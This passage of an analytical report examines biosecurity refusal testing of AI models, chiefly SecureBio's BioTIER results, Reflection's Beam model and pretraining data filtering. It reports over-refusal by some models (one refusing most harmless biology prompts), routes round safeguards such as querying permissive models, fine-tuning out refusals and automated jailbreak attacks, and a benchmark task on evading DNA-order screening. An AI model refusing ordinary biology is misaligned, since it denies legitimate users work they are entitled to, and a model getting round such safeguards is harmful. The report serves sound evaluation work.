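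Fifteen experts rated the 942 usable answers from 0 to 10, mainly for accuracy, completeness and danger. An answer passed the lower risk threshold if it scored at least 6 on all three, meaning roughly that it was mostly accurate, covered most of the necessary steps and raised some security concerns. The higher threshold required at least 8 on all three. About 10% of answers passed the lower threshold and 1% passed the higher. The average answer scored 7.3 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger, so the model was usually right but left out too much to be much help.

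The team graded the model B+ overall at the lower threshold and A- at the higher one, and concluded that it posed a relatively low risk. That seems generous, because nine accurate, complete and dangerous answers could matter more than hundreds of vague ones, especially if they covered successive steps of one task. Ackerman and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier tests in their first paper, noting that a model can fail most questions and still answer the few that together explain how to do something dangerous.

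The raters' disagreements also deserve more attention. The team discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. This removes typing errors, but it could also remove a rating from the only expert to notice a danger. The team reports that discarding these ratings moved the medians by less than 2%, which is reassuring about the averages but not about individual answers.

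Some of the paper's other figures appear inconsistent. The share of answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete is 47.6% overall but above 75% in each of the nine categories, which is impossible if both use the same definition. The paper also says that 10.1% of answers were above the lower threshold of a combined risk score, which would be about 95 answers, but it gives the number as 124. The main results of 10% and 1% agree with the breakdown by category.

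The prompts that drew the most harmful answers are the pilot's most useful product for refusal training. Ackerman and colleagues recommend them as a high-priority set for supervised fine-tuning. A developer with limited expert time could start with these prompts, because specialists have already ranked them by the harm in the model's answers.

### Whether to name a weakly guarded model

Ackerman and colleagues withheld the model's name because it refused so rarely that publicising its performance might be an information hazard. They also said the pilot was meant to demonstrate a method that would work on any model.

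The best argument for withholding the model's name is that the model is open. Nobody can recall the copies of an open model, so its name would remain useful to an attacker even after the developer released a safer version. SecureBio named GPT-5.6 Sol when it reported that the model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER test, while the best models refused over 90%. But GPT-5.6 Sol is closed, so its maker could strengthen the filters for everyone.

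But an attacker can find a permissive model by downloading several and trying them. Withholding the model's name only protects the public from attackers who wouldn't take that trouble, and they seem unlikely to get far with bacteria. Legitimate users lose more from the secrecy. A company that has built a chatbot on the model doesn't know that it should add a safety classifier, and a company choosing between models can't consider the result. Other developers may be adapting the model for their own products without realising how little it refuses. The model's maker also avoids public pressure to improve it.

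Withholding the model's name is also hard to reconcile with its B+ grade. If the model's answers are as unhelpful as that grade suggests, naming it would reveal little. Naming it would be dangerous only if the handful of worst answers matter more than the grade implies. This second possibility is more plausible, but it is a reason to warn the people who use the model.

A compromise would be to warn the developer privately first, as in software security. Ackerman and colleagues do not say whether they did. They could also have alerted the main sites that host the model, so that the sites could add filters to the versions they run. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting guidance would allow wider disclosure of a flaw after a fix or a set period, such as twelve months. Old copies of an open model never get the fix, so a time limit is more practical. Twelve months from the paper's publication will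 have passed by the end of 2026. By then many users will have moved to newer models, and the model's name will be less useful to both attackers and defenders.

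## BioTIER and the refusal rates of 52 models

SecureBio, the non-profit that made VCT, was more open about naming weak models. In July 2026 it published BioTIER with the scores of 52 models from ten developers, including some that refused almost nothing. BioTIER tests whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and answers harmless ones, so its scores are refusal data in the strict sense. The strictest model refused 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, and the most permissive refused 5.6%.

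### Who should get an answer

SecureBio's 15 experts sorted their 542 prompts by who ought to receive an answer.

| Set | Prompts | Subjects | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | 17 narrow themes with the highest risk | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | 12 themes in research open to misuse | Verified researchers |
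| Related Biology | 144 | 24 themes, 10 of them close to the boundary | Everyone |

A model open to the public should therefore refuse 398 prompts and answer 144, which are harmless. Of these 144, 60 are on subjects close to the boundary, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection, and 84 are on ordinary biology.

The dual-use set is the most debatable, because virologists ask such questions in their work. Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers answer them only for verified scientists whose institutions oversee their research. They admit that this is hard to do well, since people share logins and proof of identity does not show what someone intends.

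BioTIER scores each model as if a member of the public were asking. A model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and answered all 149 dual-use ones would score 63%, the same as a model whose filter missed 37% of the prompts in each group. The overall score therefore cannot distinguish a deliberate policy of helping scientists from an unreliable safeguard, though a developer with the full set could do so by checking the two groups separately.

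Each prompt is also labeled by theme, type of organism and the apparent skill of the person asking. A further label marks the 174 prompts about pathogens and toxins on government control lists, so that a developer could block those subjects even for verified researchers. The prompts vary in length, tone and directness, and some don't name the organism, so that it is harder for a model to succeed by reacting to alarming words.

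### How the grading works

Marshall and colleagues gave every model each prompt ten times. If the developer's system blocked the request, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three small models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. The three graders agreed on about 96% of the replies.

A reply counts as an answer if it contains the requested information, even if it is full of warnings, and as a refusal if it offers only general facts. These are good rules because they catch replies that are worded as refusals but give away the answer, as some of GPT-5.5's did.

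### How SecureBio's knowledge reaches a developer

A developer can ask SecureBio for the prompts and run the test itself. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says the prompts are available to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers through a gated request process that starts with an email. The paper does not explain how SecureBio verifies researchers, or whether a new company with no safety record would qualify.

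The copy is for testing only. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations, and it plants unique strings of characters in them so that it can detect a leak. A developer that learns its model answers most of the prompts on a dangerous topic must therefore write new prompts to fix the problem. The ban keeps BioTIER useful as a test, but each developer still has to pay specialists to write training prompts, which is the expense that pooling is supposed to reduce.

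xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, instead uses the private biology and chemistry benchmark that it developed with SecureBio. The company's condition for releasing a system is that the system answers fewer than one in 20 of the restricted queries. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) included this limit in August, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept it in December. SecureBio also helped xAI to decide which steps towards a weapon its filters should cover, as did NIST and the research organisations RAND and EBRC. This is one of the few documented cases of an outside body helping a developer to write refusal data for chemistry.

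How strict a one-in-20 limit is depends on the prompts. Only two of the 52 models, both Anthropic's, would have met it on BioTIER. xAI's Grok 4.20 answered about one in five of BioTIER's hazardous prompts in May 2026 and almost one in three in July. That does not prove that xAI broke its own rule, because its private benchmark may define restricted queries more narrowly, but outsiders cannot check this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's filter refused "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, and gives no figure to compare with the limit.

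xAI did publish figures for the later Grok 4.6. According to xAI, that model refused every dangerous query in one internal biological suite and one chemical suite. The company does not say whether either is the benchmark it built with SecureBio.

SecureBio can also keep its prompts private and test a model itself before release. For its private tests, it gives the developer overall scores but not the answers or scoring rules, so the developer cannot tune the model to particular questions. The developer may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from the public report, but cannot have an unfavourable result removed. SecureBio also withholds hazardous details, and one of its criteria for doing so is whether the material falls within BioTIER's refusal sets.

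Early access can make refusals harder to interpret. In April 2026 SecureBio had a week's access to early versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters off. The model refused fewer hazardous BioTIER prompts than GPT-5.4 had, but GPT-5.4 had its filters on, so the comparison was little guide to what the public would get. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the new model. It tended to withhold practical detail on weapons but offer high-level research direction. The biologists thought this would limit its value to novices but might help experienced scientists.

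This arrangement protects the prompts best but gives the developer the least information. A poor score can still lead to a repair, as it did when OpenAI updated GPT-6.2 Astra, but a developer that sees only a score has to find the failing topics itself.

SecureBio also delivered training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which were used directly in the design of several leading models, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Developers can use such lists to remove hazardous text from pretraining data. *2025 in Review* does not name the companies or state the terms, but it is the clearest public statement that specialist biological data has gone to developers for training as well as testing.

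When SecureBio supplies both the training data and the tests, a topic it overlooked could be missing from both, as with Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

SecureBio also takes money from the industry. It has licensed evaluations to several leading laboratories, and several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development, as did the philanthropic funders Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the prompts, the analysis or the writing. They do not name the firms, and it would be better if they did, because the study ranks AI firms against each other.

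### A gap of 90 percentage points

The models' scores on the 398 hazardous prompts cover almost the whole possible range.

| Model | Developer | Type | Hazardous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Closed | 95.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (May) | xAI | Closed | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 73.4% |
| GPT-oss 120B | OpenAI | Open-weight | 47.1% |
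| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 41.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | Closed | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open-weight | 5.6% |

GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate among the open-weight models, but it still answered more than half of the hazardous prompts. Some closed models also had low refusal rates, about 9% to 12% for Google's Gemini 2.5 models and about 11% to 26% for OpenAI's GPT-4 series. Both companies' later models refused much more often.

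Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1% of the hazardous prompts, while its larger Opus 4 refused just over 90%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's policy of applying its strongest protections to its most capable models. The company presumably had the same refusal data for both, so the gap must come mostly from its decision about where to use its safeguards, and better data would not have closed it.

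The models also differ in which prompts they refuse. Marshall and colleagues compared refusals across all 542 prompts and found that the main difference between models was how often they refused, which accounted for 61% of the variation. The next largest difference, at 10%, was related to whether a prompt was practical or conceptual. Anthropic's models more often refused conceptual questions as well as practical requests, whereas refusals by recent OpenAI and Google models were concentrated on practical requests.

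### The cost to honest users

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

These mistakes clustered near the boundary, as SecureBio emphasises, but that emphasis slightly understates how often the models refused ordinary questions. Of the 33 harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 usually refused, 23 were on close-to-boundary subjects. The other ten came from the 84 prompts on ordinary biology, such as protein engineering and structural biology, so it usually refused about one ordinary question in eight. Opus 4.7 usually refused seven of the 84.

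The newer Claude Opus 5.5 was far more restrictive. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), it answered only 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts on 29 October, so it refused about 90. Even if those refusals included all 60 close-to-boundary prompts, about 30 must have been on ordinary biology. This does not fit SecureBio's July description of over-refusal as "a minority failure mode" that came from misjudgements at the edge of risk.

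A week later the same model answered 56.7% of the harmless prompts while still refusing nearly 99% of the hazardous ones. Anthropic had evidently removed many mistaken refusals with almost no measured loss of safety, which suggests that those refusals had achieved nothing. But the model still answered a much smaller share of the harmless prompts than any of the 52 models in the original study.

Developers disagree about how much over-refusal matters. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) rates refusing legitimate biology as just as dangerous as helping an attacker, because over-refusal could hold back work such as the early detection of outbreaks. Anthropic's choices imply that it weighs these dangers differently, at least for users it has not vetted. A biologist whom Claude refuses can often ask another model, which reduces the harm to science, but an attacker can do the same.

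### What one developer's refusals are worth

DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, or 95.2%. Marshall and colleagues count a prompt as answered if the model refused it in no more than six of the ten attempts. Adding a second permissive model raised the total to 384, and six models together reached 388. All 52 models refused the remaining ten prompts, four of them on every attempt.

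Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 384 of the hazardous prompts by the same measure. For 374 of these, or 97%, at least one other model gave an answer. If all the models were equally knowledgeable, the strictest safeguards in the study would have kept almost nothing from a user willing to try other models.

The best reply to this argument is that the models are not equally knowledgeable. BioTIER records whether DeepSeek-V3.1 answered, but the answers could be wrong or too vague to use. A leading model may know things that permissive models do not, and its refusals withhold that knowledge. SecureBio cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. On this view, a strict safeguard on a leading model delays access to such knowledge until a permissive model catches up. The delay is valuable if others use it to prepare, but it is much less than permanent protection.

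A comparison among leading models avoids part of this difficulty. In July, Marshall and colleagues combined the results for four leading closed models: Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Together they answered about 60% of the hazardous prompts, and Opus 4.8 answered no prompt that the other three had all refused. So a user whom Opus refused could have got some kind of answer to most of the prompts from one of the other three. All four models refused the remaining 40%, where each company's refusals had value because the others refused too.

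The refusal rates also show why improving one weak model would achieve little. If DeepSeek released a successor that refused every hazardous prompt, the old model would remain on people's computers, and the three Mistral models in the study refused only about 10% of the hazardous prompts. An improvement from 96% to 99% at Anthropic would achieve even less against someone who tries several models. Many developers would have to refuse the same prompts to reduce the hazardous information available, which is why SecureBio wants a shared minimum standard.

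SecureBio overstates its case, though, when it writes that strict closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight ones are freely available. Some would-be attackers will not look for another model, or will not know which one to trust. The provider of a closed model can also detect and ban suspicious users, whereas nobody monitors a model that runs on a private computer. Driving attackers away from the best-monitored services therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, because it makes them harder to detect.

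### The theme that nearly every model answered

Nearly all the safeguards failed on one theme in the most dangerous set. Thirty-six of the 52 models answered every prompt on it, and none refused more than half. The theme made up over 40% of the hazardous prompts that each of the four strictest models answered, so Anthropic could remove a large share of its remaining failures by getting its models to refuse prompts on this theme alone.

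SecureBio has not named the theme, which makes the finding hard to interpret. Developers may all have overlooked the same danger, as one would expect if they relied on similar experts or similar public data. If so, there is a strong reason to share the missing prompts. Or developers may have considered the subject and judged it safe enough to discuss. Nearly every model's responses conflict with the judgment of the 15 experts, which could mean that the experts drew the line in the wrong place.

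### Scores that change within weeks

Developers of closed models can tighten or loosen their filters at any time, and they do not always announce it. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on 2 July, five to seven weeks after the first test, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Developer in the Frontier Model Forum | Hazardous prompts refused in May | In July |
|---|---|---|---|
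| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | No | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Gemini's improvement came from a filter outside the model, which produced nearly all the refusals by July. In May the model itself had produced all of them. Google's change hardly affected harmless questions, on which all four models' scores stayed within about two points. A developer with a mediocre refusal rate can apparently improve it a great deal before honest users suffer. The trade-off seems to become severe only near the highest refusal rates, where Anthropic's models are.

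GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same weeks. By July the order of the four models had changed, so anyone who had chosen between them using their May scores would have relied on an outdated ranking.

SecureBio has since begun running BioTIER regularly and publishes the results on the public dashboard it opened in June for all its model scores. Most models' results held steady between early October and early November. The refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4.7 on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered rose slightly. SecureBio traced this change, like the improvement in Opus 5.5, to the filters outside the model.

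A company usually publishes its refusal figures when it releases a model, and readers can't tell whether those figures still hold two months later. The tracker fills this gap with regular tests, which also make it harder for a company to launch with a strict filter and quietly relax it once reviewers have finished.

### Whether Forum members refuse more

If the Forum's members share useful refusal data, their models might refuse more hazardous prompts than other companies' models. The July retests allow a crude comparison. The three members' models averaged 73.6%, which is 5.6 points higher than the 68.0% scored by Grok 4.20, the only non-member's model.

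The lead disappears in the May results for the same models. The members averaged 69.2%, 11 points below the 80.2% scored by Grok, the non-member. Between the two sets of results, Google added a filter and xAI's model became more permissive, while the Forum's membership stayed the same.

Other weaknesses would remain even if the scores had been stable. One model cannot represent every company outside the Forum. The members' own scores span 43 points in July, far more than the gap between their average and Grok's score. xAI is also a poor example of a company working without outside help, since it built a benchmark with SecureBio and says it draws on the Forum's published best practices. Some of what members know may therefore have reached xAI.

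Using all 52 models would not separate the effect of Forum membership from the effects of a model's age, its type, and how much its developer wants it to refuse. Many of the lowest-scoring models come from developers outside the Forum, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, but many of those models are open-weight. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Forum member Meta, also refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous prompts.

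None of this rules out that sharing had an effect. It could have raised every member's score by ten points, and this comparison would not show it, because nobody knows what the members would have scored without sharing. The Forum has not disclosed whether its members exchanged any biological prompts before these tests.

Refusal rates by theme would be better evidence than overall scores. If one member warned the others about a gap, their refusals on that theme should rise soon afterwards, while non-members' refusals should not. SecureBio already records results by theme, so it could look for this pattern if the Forum told it when members had shared information on biology and which themes it covered. The Forum would not have to publish either the information or the themes.

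### What BioTIER does not measure

BioTIER consists of single questions in English. Marshall and colleagues did not test whether users could get an answer to a refused question by rephrasing it, building up to it over a long conversation, switching languages or using a jailbreak. A model that scores 96% may therefore be much easier to get past than its score suggests.

The harmless prompts are also generally shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones, so a model could gain points on both halves of the test by answering brief, general questions and refusing long, practical ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group keeps the framing constant and varies only the biological risk, from benign to dual-use. The paper argues that the refusal rate alone ranks leading models in the wrong order. BioTIER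 avoids the worst of that mistake by also reporting answers to harmless prompts, but matched prompts would make it clearer whether a model had recognised the risk or only the style of the prompt.

Refusal is also an imperfect measure of harm, because BioTIER does not yet grade the quality of answers and counts every prompt equally, although one answer about a critical step could matter more than 50 about minor ones. Two models with the same score could therefore pose very different dangers.

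Models are harder to test when they act as agents, opening files and carrying out analyses over many steps. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 61 routine research tasks and 46 that look routine but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones.

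Grok 4.6 did best in LatchBio's later tests. It refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and was the only model to exceed 50% on both. LatchBio attributes this mainly to the model's own intelligence, with input filters playing a smaller part than in other models it had assessed. Grok 4.6 had refused every dangerous query in xAI's internal biological suite, but it carried on with about four in ten of the tasks in which LatchBio had hidden the danger.

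## Reflection's Beam and the position of open-weight developers

Reflection AI, a New York company outside the Frontier Model Forum, used six of SecureBio's test sets on its first open-weight model, Beam. It released the weights on 16 October 2026, according to the journalist Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Its technical report, published in November with almost 40 pages on safety, is the best public evidence of what an open-weight developer can get without joining the Forum. Reflection got recent versions of the tests but does not mention receiving any refusal data to train on from the Forum, SecureBio or a government.

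### The tests and Beam's scores

Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models. SecureBio made all the tests below, and it built ABC-Bench with the research organisation Active Site.

| Test | What the model must do | Beam | Best of the 13 models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Answer questions on routine laboratory work | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
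| World-Class Biology | Solve advanced research problems in writing | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |
| VCT, text questions only | Answer questions on practical virology | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answer questions on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) | 31% |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment Design | Divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory can order and rejoin | 82.1% | 100% (three models) | – |
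| ABC-Bench, Screening Evasion | Get a sequence past the checks on DNA orders | 27.9% | 46.2% (Kimi K3) | – |
| BioTIER, hazardous prompts | Refuse | 64.6% | 77.1% (Muse Glimmer) | – |
| BioTIER, harmless prompts | Answer | 97.2% | 100% | – |

Some of this material is more sensitive than questions alone. Each of the 96 questions in World-Class Biology comes with an explanation of the right answer and an expert's marking guide, and Reflection used both to grade the models. ABC-Bench gives a model software tools and sets it multi-step tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's design but withholds the prompt for the Screening Evasion task. Reflection ran that task, so it must have received the prompt privately.

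Reflection has not disclosed what it agreed to in return. SecureBio's ban on training with its tests presumably applied. In an undated plan for an earlier test of laboratory skills, SecureBio reserved the right to give "conditional access depending on the context and request". SecureBio evidently gave Reflection recent questions, since Reflection's copies of VCT and the pathogen test dated from July 2026.

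SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, whereas Reflection ran the tests on Beam and reported the scores itself. But anyone who has the prompts can download Beam and repeat the tests, which is harder with a closed model whose filters may change within weeks.

Beam ranked in the middle of the group on general biology and first on dangerous pathogens, less than one percentage point ahead of second-placed GLM-5.2. On BioTIER's hazardous prompts, only Meta's Muse Glimmer and OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had refusal rates close to Beam's. The other ten models refused 35.9% or fewer. Reflection, which is not a Forum member, therefore matched two members on the kind of test that shared refusal data should help with most.

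The BioTIER scores may be too high. Three open models voted on whether each reply was a refusal, and Reflection also tested all three. GPT-oss 120B refused 61.3% of the hazardous prompts by this method but only 47.1% when Marshall and colleagues tested it. The two tests also used different numbers of attempts, and possibly different settings, so the graders may not explain the gap. Even so, comparing Beam's 64.6% with scores from SecureBio's own study would be unreliable.

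Beam also never refused the Screening Evasion task. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and two recent Claude models refused it every time, even though the prompt hides the purpose of the work. Beam's refusal training apparently did not prepare it to detect a hazard in a technical task.

### A risk rating relative to other open models

Reflection rated Beam's biological and chemical risks as "Limited", meaning that the model adds no material danger compared with similar open-weight models. This comparison is a sensible way to judge whether withholding Beam would protect anyone. It is flawed as a rule for the whole industry, because if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully claim to have added almost no danger while the total danger keeps growing.

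Part of the evidence for the rating was a planning study with 20 people who had no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with only the model for help. Nobody carried out the plans.

Nemesys Insights, the company that made B3, worked with outside experts on a scoring guide with 14 indicators of a workable plan. They left out several important indicators so that the guide would not become hazardous. One expert then scored the plans.

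The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant.

The company nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the study cannot show this because it had no comparison group using only web search. Reflection also does not explain whether Beam's users failed because the model refused to help or because its help was poor. The distinction matters a great deal for an open-weight model because other people can remove its refusals.

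Reflection reports no test of Beam after such a change, although it offers the model as a base for fine-tuning. It did check that compressed versions, which need less memory, refuse about as often as the original. A worst-case test would have been more informative about the risk of releasing the weights.

### Chemical weapons

For chemistry, Reflection had no expert-written, restricted refusal test comparable to BioTIER. It used WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions that measures knowledge rather than refusal and leaves out information its makers considered too sensitive. Beam scored 62.4%, towards the lower end of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%. Random guessing would score 25%. Because the questions are public, some models may have seen them in training.

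Reflection did test chemical refusals in two other ways. In its own test suite, Iris Safety Evaluations, Beam declined or redirected 86.2% of harmful chemical requests. Reflection also hired the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker made up to 200 attempts on each scenario. The attacker succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the scenarios in both biology and chemistry. Reflection says there were 50 scenarios in each field, but its breakdowns by subject add up to 150. In chemistry, 65 of those 150 concern explosives or illegal drugs, so the chemistry result is only partly about chemical weapons.

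### How Beam learned to refuse

Reflection AI trained one copy of the model on safety and alignment, in two stages, and another for general ability. It later combined the behaviour of the two copies.

In the first stage, a model read Reflection's safety policy and wrote several possible answers to each request, along with its reasoning. A second model discarded answers that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it did not simply recite the policy. Reflection then removed the policy from the prompts and trained Beam on the result, so that Beam had to learn to apply the principles without seeing them. Safety examples made up 1.6% of this stage's training data.

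The second stage used reinforcement learning. A judging model rewarded the safety copy for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. The safety copy became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones, which is perhaps unsurprising given that ratio. Combining the two copies then reversed most of the loss on harmless requests and about half of the gain on harmful ones.

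The training data included synthetic prompts from Reflection's own system, material from commercial vendors that people had written or selected, and synthetic jailbreaks from Gray Swan. Two contractors, Handshake and Mercor, also spent a combined 1,500 hours trying to make the model misbehave, and Reflection added failures from earlier rounds to the training data. The company does not say how many of the biological examples were written by biologists.

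A developer outside the Forum can therefore buy refusal data, but it is less clear whether it can buy good biological refusal data. In Reflection's test suite, Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful biological requests, its lowest rate in any of the 15 categories. Muse Glimmer's rate was 87.4%. Biology may be a harder category, but Beam's low rate would also be expected if Reflection had plenty of general safety data and too little from specialists.

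Reflection plans to open-source the test suite, which includes 100 conversations on biological weapons and 100 on chemical weapons. Human labels mark requests as clearly harmless, borderline or clearly harmful. If Reflection publishes all of these conversations, academics and small developers will have access to the kind of test data that others keep private. The company has not said whether it will withhold the biological and chemical conversations.

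### Who has access to what

| Open-weight developers | Restricted biology tests | Shared refusal data for training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Meta, both Forum members | Available through the Forum; OpenAI has also used ABC-Bench | The Forum's agreement permits it; neither has confirmed receiving any |
| Reflection | Six sets from SecureBio | None on record; it used its own data and bought more |
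| Mistral | No public record | No public record |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Qwen and Z.ai | No public record of access, though outsiders test their models | No public record |

Reflection could learn from BioTIER that Beam answers about a third of the hazardous prompts, but it still had to find its own training examples, and its vendors might not know what to write.

Reflection is also an unusually easy applicant to approve. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has deals with several US government agencies and computing agreements worth billions of dollars. We can therefore infer little from its success about how SecureBio would treat a five-person company or a university spin-off. The Forum's planned pilot with non-members would start with other frontier companies, so it might include Reflection but probably not organizations like these.

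There appears to be no public evidence that any of the four Chinese developers has requested, received or been denied restricted refusal data. SecureBio's public dashboard includes models from nine companies, and UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, but evaluators can test an open model without giving its developer anything. American companies may also hesitate to offer data, since the Forum's director has told Congress that they need clearer guidance on export controls.

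The Chinese developers have shown some interest in refusals. On Reflection's tests, Kimi K3 refused or redirected 63.0% of harmful biological requests, up from 52.4% for the earlier Kimi K2.6. Its chemical score rose from 61.6% to 75.3%, and its score on radiological and nuclear weapons rose by a similar amount. Kimi K3 refused less than its predecessor in several other categories, including cyberattacks and hate speech, so the gains on weapons look deliberate. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's newer models also refused more biological requests than their older ones.

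Yet each of these models refused at most 35.9% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. BioTIER is more lenient in one respect, because it counts a reply that gives only general facts as a refusal, while Reflection's suite counts it as an answer. The Chinese models seem to recognise many ordinary dangerous requests but miss most of those written by specialists. Specialist refusal data, if shared, would be most useful for closing this gap.

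### The argument from fine-tuning

Anyone can fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, points this out in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, as does the researcher O'Brien in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. A few hundred steps of further training can undo refusal training at negligible cost, and whoever runs the model can leave out a safety classifier. Critics of sharing can therefore object that good refusal data is wasted on open-weight developers.

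But many people use open models without modifying them. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how a researcher asked several models a question about preparing clinical samples, using an online service and spending $4.59 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The unmodified open models all answered, and a molecular biologist scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek at 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5.

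That convenience is available to everyone, including people with bad intentions and no technical skill. If the model refused hazardous requests by default, they would at least have to find or make a modified version. Beam's size strengthens this argument. With 501 billion parameters, it needs far more hardware than most people own, so most users will probably reach it through a hosting company, which could add a classifier trained on shared data.

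The experiment also shows why default refusals shouldn't be too broad. The researcher's question was legitimate, and the open models were useful because they answered it. An open-weight developer whose model refused as cautiously as Opus 5.5 would drive away biologists without stopping anyone able to fine-tune the model. Such a developer therefore needs the harmless requests in a refusal dataset as much as the hazardous ones.

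Default refusals will probably stop fewer people as AI makes technical work easier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models. This is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone, but it does not make them useless today.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model

Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the data used for pretraining, the main training run, so that the model never learns it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers used a classifier to find harmful text about CBRN weapons and trained models from scratch without it. The models' accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, but they kept their useful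 abilities. On a four-choice test, for example, a model that would have scored 55% would score about 45%, losing a third of its 30-point lead over the 25% expected from random guessing.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, tested whether someone could put the knowledge back, a question that experiment had left open. The researchers removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such training, with no loss of general ability. According to UK AISI, which took part, filtering can be more than ten times as effective against this kind of tampering as defences added after training.

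Even a tenfold increase can leave the cost small, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of those fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable data. They also note that filtering may be less effective when a user can supply the missing information in a prompt. A model with web search might also find that information online.

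Their own study, led by UK AISI and the University of Oxford and published in October 2026, examined whether filtering works better in specialised biological models. A protein language model learns from protein sequences instead of sentences, by guessing amino acids hidden during training. Scientists can use it to predict a mutation's effects, which is valuable in medicine but might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and some have cited filtering as a justification, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

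Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on unfiltered and filtered data. The four filters ranged from one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the training entries) to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). The team compared the models on viral and non-viral proteins, then fine-tuned filtered models on the removed sequences to measure how much computing they needed to match the unfiltered ones.

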